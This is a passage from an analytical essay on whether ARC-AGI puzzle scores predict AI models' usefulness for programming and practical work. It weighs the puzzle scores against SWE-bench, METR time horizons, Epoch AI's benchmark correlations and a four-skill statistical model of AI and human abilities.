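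Programming scores were rising well before o3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* gives SWE-bench Verified scores of 50.8% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, each about 20 points above GPT-4o. Neither was a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, whose full version scored about 49%. So models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified without the ability that ARC-AGI-1 supposedly detected, and the first reasoning models did no better.

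Reasoning models also made large gains on other tests before they did on ARC-AGI-1. o1-preview, released in September 2024, improved greatly on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It scored 18% on the semi-private ARC puzzles, compared with 14% for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released that summer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called o1 a "paradigm shift" from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, but concluded that o1 was still fitting its training data and would struggle with problems that need new reasoning. The 2026 account names o1 alongside o3 as the breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 but doesn't mention how modest o1's first result was.

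When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the model improved on programming and mathematics benchmarks as well as on ARC-AGI-1. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* lists the ARC-AGI-1 result beside a gain of 22.8 points over o1 on SWE-bench Verified. The best score on FrontierMath, which SiliconANGLE (2024) describes as a set of several hundred advanced problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped to write, rose from about 2% to 25.2%. The programmer Simon Willison took notes during the launch and recorded ratings on Codeforces, a competitive programming site with chess-style ratings, of 1258 for o1-preview, 1891 for o1 and 2727 for o3. Because OpenAI published these programming scores on the same day as the ARC-AGI-1 result, readers could use them to judge whether o3 could program and did not have to infer it from ARC-AGI-1.

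ARC-AGI-2 scores rose too late to forecast coding agents. In May 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 72.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified but solved 5.9% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Codex and Claude Code were both in use by June. ARC-AGI-2 scores began to climb steeply in the autumn, which confirmed progress that programmers had already noticed.

The last two rows are more favorable to ARC Prize. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the SWE-bench score rose by half a point, while the ARC-AGI-2 score rose by 31 points and METR's time horizon estimate more than doubled. SWE-bench scores were probably already near their ceiling, while ARC-AGI-2 could still detect an improvement that also appeared on METR's longer tasks. However, this is only one pair of models, and METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, running from under three hours to just over twelve, which includes its estimate for Opus 4.6.

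Dates and scores like these can establish a rough order but not precise gaps. Companies run SWE-bench with their own software around the model, and that software greatly affects the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, upgraded its testing software and raised its token limits in February 2026, and the models it retested then scored significantly higher, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. METR has also revised its estimates, lowering those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

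### Five years of low scores

ARC Prize can reasonably reply that ARC-AGI-1 scores didn't need to rise before SWE-bench scores, because their contribution was to show what kind of change had taken place. SWE-bench scores rose when companies enlarged their models, when they added training on code, and again when they added reasoning, so a further rise in December 2024 could have been more of the same. Pretrained models had barely improved on ARC-AGI-1 in that time, so when a model suddenly did well there, an observer could tell that something other than scale had changed.

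The released o3 supports this reply better than the early version does. It had no direct training on the puzzles and used far less computing power, yet it scored 53% at a medium setting, ten times GPT-4o's score. Indirect practice may explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, since GPT-4o's developers also had access to the public puzzles.

But the low scores came only from language models that answered directly. Before o1-preview's release, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had reached 43% with GPT-4o by having it write 2,048 small programs per puzzle and checking them against the demonstrations. ARC Prize says that a brute-force search without AI could solve at least half of the puzzles. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 was therefore not enough to prove that a model was of a new kind, because an observer also had to know how the system had produced the score.

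The reason earlier language models failed is also not certain. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the pseudonymous researcher anokas took puzzles that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had solved and doubled every row and column, which enlarged the grid without changing the rule. In the example shown, o1-mini consistently failed the enlarged puzzle. If trouble with large grids caused many of the earlier failures, some of o3's improvement may come from keeping track of long inputs better rather than reasoning better about new rules. Keeping track of long inputs is also useful in programming, but it isn't the skill ARC Prize says the test isolated.

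METR's time horizon also barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then grew twelvefold by Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. This measure of practical work shows roughly the same break as ARC-AGI-1, which makes it more likely that the break was real, but also means that ARC-AGI-1 was not the only test that could show it. ARC Prize can fairly answer that METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and calculated the earlier values afterwards, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had been in use since 2019.

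### Did o3 succeed by mass trial and error?

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, draw the opposite lesson from o3, arguing that its score shows the limits of ARC-AGI-1 as a test of intelligence. Every puzzle requires the solver to find the right combination of a small number of basic operations on grids, and the solver can check any proposed rule against the demonstrations before answering. A system with enough computing power can therefore try combinations until one fits.

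Pfister and Jud say most problems outside the test are different. The hardest part is often deciding how to represent the problem, which ARC-AGI-1 has already done for the solver. People also often get only one or a few attempts. For example, someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine ruins the drink, and a driver can't try a thousand ways of taking a bend. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3 owed its score to knowledge and computing power, not to intelligence.

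They are probably right about the puzzles but overstate the case about o3. OpenAI did not disclose how the model worked, and the account of a vast search is Chollet's speculation. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction, reports in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disputed that account, though he was also speculating. As Mitchell understands the procedure, o3 made its attempts independently and submitted the most common answer, which is different from testing each candidate rule. It scored 75.7% with six attempts, and the remaining thousand or so added 12 points. The released model later scored 60.8% at 50 cents a puzzle. Mitchell also asked whether o3 had learned general concepts or something narrower that happened to work on these grids, which is still an open question. Mitchell proposed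 testing it on variants of the same puzzles and on the same concepts outside ARC.

The critique is less damaging for programming than for other work. A programmer can usually run the code, see what fails and try again, and Pfister and Jud say this same feature makes ARC puzzles easy for machines. *ARC-AGI-3* says that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and it offers an exact check on correctness. Another possible explanation for why puzzle scores and coding tools rose in the same period, then, is that both reward a model that can propose solutions and check them. If so, ARC-AGI scores should be a poorer guide to work without such a check, such as a legal brief or a client's design project.

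### Detecting a change and ranking models

ARC Prize's argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that ARC-AGI-1 marked the arrival of a new kind of system. The evidence for this is fairly good, although the first reasoning model barely stood out. The second is that a model with a higher score will be more useful than its competitors. A test could detect a new ability without predicting which model is more useful, because models that all have the ability may differ at work for unrelated reasons.

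In June 2025, ARC Prize described ARC-AGI-1 as the better tool for comparing AI systems and gave buying advice based on its results. It recommended o3 to people who needed the highest accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Flash to those who wanted a balance of accuracy and cost. In its table, o3 scored 25 points higher than Claude Opus 4 on ARC-AGI-1. On METR's tasks the two were close, at 121 minutes for o3 and 101 for Opus 4, with heavily overlapping margins of error. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21 points lower than o3 on ARC-AGI-1, but its SWE-bench score was a point higher than the one OpenAI had announced for o3 the previous December. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4 scored higher than o3.

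METR's measure is an imperfect standard of usefulness. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that a two-hour task is one that a newcomer to the project could finish in two hours. Still, a buyer choosing between o3 and Claude for programming in mid-2025 would have learned more from either programming measure than from the 25-point gap on ARC-AGI-1.

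## Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks

A handful of models from 2025 is too few to settle whether ARC-AGI generally ranks models by their usefulness. Epoch AI has used its Benchmarking Hub, a much larger collection of results, to measure how strongly scores on different AI benchmarks correlate. Its figures suggest that almost any two benchmarks will correlate, including ARC-AGI and tests of practical work. They also show why such a correlation may not help someone much in choosing between current models.

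### Agreement among 15 benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated Spearman rank correlations for every pair among 15 benchmarks (one passage of its write-up says 17). Most models have results on only some benchmarks, so Epoch kept a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation across the 105 pairs was 0.73.

Epoch then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. One sentence of the write-up reverses these figures, but Epoch confirms in its newsletter that correlations are higher within categories.

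The difference is small in practice. If scores follow bell curves and two models are chosen at random, the model that scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about 80% of the time when the correlation is 0.79, and about 75% of the time when it is 0.68. A mathematics score therefore predicts the order of models on a coding test almost as well as another coding score does.

Individual correlations can be very imprecise, since two benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. The median correlation across 105 pairs of benchmarks is more reliable than any single one, but many pairs share the same models, so their errors tend to go in the same direction.

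### Where ARC-AGI stands

Epoch's written account of the study does not list the 15 benchmarks or give a figure for ARC-AGI. The data for a proper calculation do exist, and anyone can download Epoch AI's benchmark results. The 59 benchmarks in its overall index of model capability now include ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, SWE-bench Verified, GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizon.

The correlations below are a rough substitute for Epoch's. They use a few scores that ARC Prize, METR and others have published, not Epoch's full data, and two of the three rows have fewer than the five shared models Epoch requires.

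| Tests compared | Models | Released | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 and METR time horizon | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2023 to February 2026 | 1.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 and SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o, early o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2024 to February 2026 | 0.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 and METR time horizon | o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2025 to February 2026 | 0.8 |

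The perfect correlation in the first row is less impressive because the same five models' release dates have a correlation of 0.9 with both tests. Only o3 and Claude Opus 4, released a month apart, are out of date order. Correlations are much less consistent among models of about the same age. ARC Prize dates the five models in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comparison to within three months of one another, and among them ARC-AGI-2 had a correlation of 0.8 with one coding test and −0.5 with another.

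A post on the forum LessWrong, *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, used Epoch's data to sort 27 benchmarks into groups. It converted each score into the number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average. The distance between two benchmarks was the average gap between these numbers for the models that had taken both. One group included SWE-bench Verified, GDPval, chess puzzles and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line. Another included ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, METR's time horizon, very hard mathematics and GSO, a test of making software run faster.

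This method places ARC-AGI close to some measures of practical work and far from others, but the groups are too unreliable to conclude much from them. A version of SWE-bench in which models work only through a terminal landed in ARC-AGI's group, while SWE-bench Verified landed in a different one, although both consist of similar software repairs. The results also depend on which models were tested on each benchmark, since an average model looks stronger when the others are weak. Epoch AI acknowledges that the distances are noisy, and its best explanation for ARC-AGI's group is that it contains the "leftovers", recent and difficult tests that older models fail.

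### How release dates inflate a correlation

Epoch warns that benchmarks tend to have higher correlations when they cover models with a wide range of release dates. Its METR results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which may lower its correlations with other benchmarks.

Suppose three newer models beat three older ones on both puzzles and work. Within each generation, however, the models that score higher on puzzles score lower on work. In this table, rank 1 is the lowest score and rank 6 the highest.

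| Model | Generation | Puzzle rank | Work rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Older | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | Older | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | Older | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | Newer | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| E | Newer | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| F | Newer | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so the correlation across all six models is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.54

For the three older models alone, the squared differences add up to 8, and

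ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (3 × 8) = −1

The correlation among the newer models is also −1. A customer who chose F from these three for its puzzle score would get the one that does worst at work, even though the overall correlation is positive.

Adding more generations built the same way raises the overall correlation to 0.80 with three and 0.93 with five, while the correlation within each generation stays at −1. Real tests are very unlikely to disagree this completely, but a correlation of 0.73 across several years of models is compatible with a strong positive correlation, no correlation or even a negative one among the models on sale at any one time.

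Release date explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) from a July 2026 leaderboard, all with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, stood in for paid or multi-step work. ARC-AGI was not among the 12. Release timing and scale accounted for about 46% of the variation in scores on the work benchmarks, while a model's average on the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77%. Other test scores therefore help a good deal in predicting work scores even when the model's age is known. Zhu still advises buyers to compare models from the same release window.

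Even models of the same age can differ greatly in size and cost. The entries that ARC Prize dates between June and November 2026 score from 1.9% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. If a study includes both small, cheap models and the most expensive ones, almost any two tests will rank the models similarly. ARC-AGI-2 does little to distinguish the top models, since 13 of the 38 entries score between 89% and 96%.

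### The general capability factor

Rank correlations compare two benchmarks at a time, while principal component analysis looks for patterns across all of them at once. With two benchmarks, each model is a point on a graph, with its score on one benchmark along the bottom and its score on the other up the side. If models that score high on one benchmark also tend to score high on the other, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of the model's scores. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first. The same procedure works with 30 benchmarks, which are too many to graph.

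Each component accounts for a share of the variance, which is the total spread of the points. If K benchmarks are on a common scale and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

With 15 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, the first component's share would be 75%. The formula fits real data fairly well. For Zhu's 12 benchmarks, which have an average rank correlation of 0.79, it gives a share of 81%, and the actual share is 79%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of describing high correlations between benchmarks, and a wide range of release dates inflates both.

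Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind its index. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The benchmarks' weights in it were all positive and fairly even. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest at 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified had 0.23. Epoch calls this component "General Capability" because a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

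The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of long tasks with tools, such as using a computer or doing office work in a simulated company. It gave negative weights to vision tests and to FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. A model scores high on this component if it is better at long tasks than its vision and mathematics scores would suggest. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 lowest.

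ARC-AGI does not appear in the published weights for either component. Epoch used only benchmarks created in 2023 or later, which excludes ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 is recent enough but was probably not in the data either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the component analysis as using essentially the same data as its own, and its list of benchmarks includes ARC-AGI from 2019 but not ARC-AGI-2. The analysis therefore cannot show whether ARC-AGI belongs with general capability, with long practical tasks, or with vision and mathematics. A later statistical model that separates puzzle skill from long tasks does include ARC-AGI.

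Epoch's analysis may make the first component look larger than it is. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch filled the gaps using the scores of the five most similar models, which probably makes models look more consistent across benchmarks than they are. But other research has also found a dominant first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests.

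### How well a single number predicts practical ability

Epoch's index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues set out the formula behind it:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

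They then tested whether capability on this scale could predict METR's time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had tested and checked it on the rest. The general measure accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks on which they could run the same check. SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the average time horizon for every model, even though METR's tasks are also mostly about software.

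This is a reason not to rely on any single benchmark, even one that resembles the work in question. Ho and colleagues do not report a separate result for ARC-AGI. The 85% would probably be lower among models of the same age, since METR's time horizons have grown so quickly. Epoch's current index includes METR's time horizon, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so any correlation between one of these tests and the index is partly due to the test being in the index.

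Tests designed around a particular occupation may predict performance on professional work better than general ones. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) built such tests and found an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models' scores on them and their GDPval scores for the same occupations. In most cases the occupational tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as existing capability benchmarks did, though according to Zhu the comparison covered only ten models.

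### Whether the general factor is weakening

If companies now specialise more, a puzzle score should predict other abilities less well than it did a few years ago. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for this decline in 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The dataset covered 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five benchmarks in the main analysis: two mathematics tests, a coding test, a general knowledge test and GPQA Diamond.

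The first component accounted for 90% of the variance among those 19 models. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, and all ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated. This is good evidence that the general factor reflects more than steady progress over time, although removing a time trend does not remove differences in size and cost between models.

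When Krakauer analysed shorter periods separately, the first component's share on the same five benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. In the first period, companies mostly built larger versions of the same kind of model, but later they also pursued different designs, extra training on code and step-by-step reasoning.

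The drop has other possible explanations. Each period contained only seven models. The first period lasted 13 months and the second six, so progress over time would have inflated the first figure more. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and correlations tend to fall as models approach a test's maximum score. A further drop to 64% after September 2024 comes from four models and four benchmarks, too few for Krakauer's significance test. Krakauer found no significant second component in any period that could be tested.

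Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, where progress on one ability comes at the expense of another. After removing the first component, the average correlation between benchmarks was −0.24. But it would be about −0.25 even without any trade-offs. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, a model's remaining differences from its general level must add up to roughly zero, so a positive difference on one benchmark requires negative differences elsewhere. This makes the average correlation about −1 ÷ (5 − 1).

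The study provides no direct evidence about ARC-AGI. One of its 14 benchmarks is called ARC, but this is almost certainly the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, an unrelated set of science questions. The general factor may also differ from the fluid intelligence that ARC Prize says its puzzles test. Krakauer cites a study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who also found a strong general factor but compared it to crystallized intelligence (learned knowledge) and found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

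### One ability or many separate investments

Epoch offers two explanations for why one component dominates, the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for work on all of these abilities.

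An AI system's skill at one task sometimes carries over to others, but not always. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text, and they also beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch thinks its second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long practical tasks, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch gives somewhat more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general ability were enough. It concedes that training on this data might still improve performance on other tasks.

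It suggests testing the question with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. If scores on it still follow general capability, that would favour the deep world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) comes fairly close to such a test. Models forecast events in simulated worlds, and all nine of the benchmark's scores correlated positively with Epoch's index across 24 models. But this result has the familiar problem that better and newer models may do better at almost anything. Individual models also moved by up to 13 places when the researchers changed the prompts.

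ARC-AGI-1 was once a good candidate for this test too. Scores on most benchmarks rose between 2019 and 2024 while scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely moved. That seems to favour the contingent world, but a single ability could produce the same pattern, because Epoch's index uses an S-shaped curve in which scores on a very difficult benchmark stay near 0% until models are capable enough to make progress on it. Epoch points out that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so a famous exception like ARC-AGI-1 is not a fair sample of unusual tests. Newer ARC-AGI-1 scores are less useful for this test because developers now train models on similar puzzles.

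If the deep explanation were entirely correct, a developer who trained a model only on puzzles could raise its puzzle scores only by raising its underlying ability, so the model would also get better at programming and office work. Under a purely contingent explanation, the model would get better only at puzzles, and the developer would have to train every other skill separately. The truth is probably somewhere in between, with some benefit for tasks that use similar reasoning and little for those that depend on professional knowledge.

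Epoch's correlations cannot show how large that benefit would be, because they come mostly from models whose developers were trying to improve many abilities at once. Ho and colleagues excluded systems heavily optimised for one benchmark.

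## A statistical model that separates puzzle skill from long practical tasks

Epoch AI's index gives each AI model a single number for capability. In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to place people on the same kind of scale. The results made sense only after the lab removed ARC-AGI and seven other benchmarks. In September 2026 it published a new version that keeps these benchmarks and gives every AI model and every group of people four skill scores instead of one number. In this version, the ARC-AGI tests depend mainly on one skill and the Remote Labor Index on another.

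### Why one scale was not enough

In the earlier study, the lab collected published human scores and treated each group of people as if it were another AI model. Average people were mostly paid online workers. Skilled generalists had an advanced education outside the subject of the test, and domain experts usually had or were pursuing a PhD in it. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people came out more capable than generalists or experts.

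This happened partly because the groups had taken different tests. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but used to be hard for AI models. A benchmark's difficulty on the scale is based on how badly AI models do on it, so average people's high scores counted for a lot. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard scientific tests. On GPQA Diamond, they scored 21.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

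The lab then filled some of the gaps by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% on any test where average people scored above 90%. With those scores added, most expert groups again ranked higher than average people, but average people still ranked higher than they should have.

Better data would solve only part of the problem. On a single scale, the more capable person or model should score higher on every benchmark. A person who beats an AI model on ARC-AGI-1 but loses to it on GPQA Diamond would have to be both more and less capable than the model. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar problem with highly specialised models, which may get a low score on its index despite being very capable in their own field.

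The lab overstates the contrast when it describes most people as nearly perfect on ARC-AGI. In its own table, average people score 77% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The scores near 100% come from a group of science and engineering graduates and from panels rather than individuals. People were still far ahead of older models such as GPT-4o, but not of the best current ones.

### How the model works

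The lab's formula for the score that a test-taker should get on a benchmark is

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each θ is the test-taker's ability at one of the four skills. Each loading a sets how much that skill counts on the benchmark. The difficulty d is the level the weighted skills must exceed for the test-taker to score above the midpoint. The guessing floor g is the score that random answers would get, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index.

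Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1.5 at puzzles and −0.5 at long practical tasks, and that the other two skills don't matter. The table shows the formula's results for three invented benchmarks, each with a guessing floor of zero.

| Benchmark | Puzzle loading | Practical loading | Difficulty | Weighted skills minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle test | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.0 − 0.1 − 1 = 1.9 | 87% |
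| Work test | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.3 − 1.0 − 1 = −1.7 | 15% |
| Mixed test | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0 | 50% |

A second model with the two abilities swapped would score 15% on the puzzle test and 87% on the work test. No single ability scale could produce both models' scores. If the work test had four options per question, the first model's score on it would rise to 37%, because it would guess some answers correctly.

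On the mixed test, the first model's skill at puzzles makes up for its weakness at practical tasks. Real work often allows less of this compensation. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, a single serious flaw usually means failure. The lab tried a version of the formula in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. An intermediate version worked only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

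All the loadings are positive, so a higher skill cannot lower a score. If AI models that were better at puzzles tended to be worse at work, this would have to appear as a negative correlation between the two abilities.

### The four skills

The skills come out of the calculation without names, so the lab named each one based on the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it.

| Skill | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people |
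|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | About level with skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP biology and chemistry, GPQA science questions, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, AI2 Reasoning Challenge | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on recent models |

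In VPCT, a model sees a ball above a set of ramps and has to predict which bucket the ball will land in. GBAEval is a large programming project in which an AI agent has to build, from scratch, a working emulator of the Game Boy Advance handheld games console. According to Epoch AI, the graders feed the same button presses to the new emulator and an established one, then compare the pictures. They also test the new emulator's sound and how well it imitates the hardware.

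GBAEval and SWE-Bench Pro consist of software tasks, while the Remote Labor Index includes architecture and video, but all three require an AI system to keep working through a long task. An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle requires only a single answer, so the difference between the two skills could mostly be the ability to sustain work and use tools.

"Fluid Intelligence" is the lab's interpretation, and others are possible. ARC-AGI and VPCT both require understanding how things are arranged in space, so the skill could be largely spatial perception. That would fit the finding that o1-mini solved an ARC puzzle but failed the same puzzle when the grid was enlarged. The skill is probably not just whatever people find easy and AI models find hard, because the lab had also removed OpenBookQA from its earlier study for being too easy for people, yet that benchmark ended up under Legacy QA.

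The "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found gives some support for the split between puzzle skill and long practical tasks, because it puts VPCT and long tasks with tools on opposite sides. But it also puts very hard mathematics on the same side as VPCT, whereas the lab's model groups advanced mathematics with scientific knowledge.

### How well the data support the split

The table of scores behind the model is 94% empty. A test-taker has about six scores on average, and the calculation estimates four abilities from them. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit such sparse data equally well. When the lab made no further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of skills.

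The lab then added two assumptions. The first is that some groups of people are at least as good as others at every skill, so domain experts can't rank below skilled generalists, and a committee can't rank below one of its members. With this assumption alone, the runs still produced two sets of skills. The second is that each release in a family of AI models, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before it, with a larger expected gain when more time passes between releases. The scores can override this assumption. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills.

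Neither assumption refers to puzzles or work, so the lab did not build the split between them into the model. But it used the assumptions to choose between rival solutions, and it does not report whether ARC-AGI and the Remote Labor Index were also on separate axes in those it discarded.

The best evidence for several skills is that the model predicts missing scores better with four skills than with one. The lab estimated the probability the model would give each known score if that score were missing from the data, then added up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total was about 1,000 higher with four skills than with one, with a standard error of 33. The four-skill total was also 191 higher than the total with three skills, and 107 higher than the total with four skills but neither assumption. This is strong evidence that one skill is too few, and weaker evidence for this particular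 set of four. Zhu cites one study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60, and notes that the number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding how many to keep.

People's unusual pattern of scores could have caused some of the improvement over a single scale, since the one-skill version in this comparison included the benchmarks that people find easy. That pattern is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the lab's table contains only 52 human scores. However, the lab reports no version fitted only to AI models, which would be more relevant to a customer choosing between AI models.

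The skills may also partly reflect when developers built and tested their models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that factors extracted from benchmark scores often stand in for model size, and the four-skill model does not adjust for size or cost. Age clearly matters for Legacy QA, because the eight benchmarks that define it most purely were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier. Missing scores make this problem worse. The first attempt at *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* filled the gaps with average scores and ended up grouping benchmarks by release date. Release date can't fully explain the skill that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both define, because they came out more than five years apart.

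The final version of the clustering also conflicts with the lab's model, since it put both ARC-AGI tests in the same group as METR's time horizon. The lab's model deserves more weight because it includes uncertainty estimates and was tested on left-out scores, but the conflict is a reason not to treat the boundary between puzzles and long tasks as settled.

### The comparison with people

The lab estimates that in late August 2026 the best AI models were reaching the level of skilled generalists at long practical tasks, and it expects them to surpass committees of domain experts by mid-2027. On Fluid Intelligence, it puts the best models above average people and roughly level with skilled generalists, although elsewhere it puts generalists ahead. If the trend continues, it expects models to match domain experts in spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028.

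The evidence for these comparisons is much weaker than the evidence for separate skills. No domain expert or top performer in the lab's table has a score on ARC-AGI or VPCT. Their estimated lead at puzzles comes largely from the graduates' 98% score on ARC-AGI-1 and the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. That assumption is doubtful for puzzles, because ARC Prize found no clear link between people's ARC-AGI-2 results and their occupations or technical experience.

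The evidence on practical tasks is just as limited, since none of the 52 human scores comes from the Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro or GBAEval. The closest is the 72.4% scored on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer, by students who did not know the software. An AI model could match these students without matching the freelancers who completed the Remote Labor Index projects.

Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those runs, people's ability at long practical tasks was 2.71 units lower on average, and AI models were about to overtake every human group. People's puzzle ability was 0.71 units higher, which put the average person above the best AI models. The puzzle result is hard to believe, because Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten the average person's scores in the lab's table on both ARC-AGI tests in February 2026. The best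 AI models had the same positions in all ten runs, so the disagreement does not affect comparisons between them.

A commenter on the earlier study objected that its claims about AI models overtaking people could not be true in any ordinary sense, because average people, skilled generalists and experts can all still find jobs. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab agreed that matching experts on benchmarks does not mean replacing them at work, but replied that real experts had taken these tests and done worse than the leading models. It hoped that adding more skills and more complex benchmarks would make the difference between matching experts and replacing them clearer. The four-skill model does this to some extent, because high scores on science questions no longer count as skill at long tasks.

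### Separate skills can still be correlated

The study is good evidence for the discriminant validity of ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI scores follow a different pattern from scores on science questions and long practical tasks. ARC-AGI scores could still predict performance at work, just as height helps predict weight even though they are different quantities. If one test measured only puzzle skill and another only practical skill, both without error, the correlation between their scores would equal the correlation between the two skills, which could be anywhere from strongly negative to nearly perfect.

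The lab gives no figure for the correlation between Fluid Intelligence and Agentic Capabilities. It is almost certainly positive across all the models in the data, because the best models have improved at both skills over time. The assumption that later releases are better also pushes the estimates in that direction. A correlation among models of about the same age would be more useful. The lab has published its code, so other researchers could calculate this, although many models have too few scores for a precise estimate.

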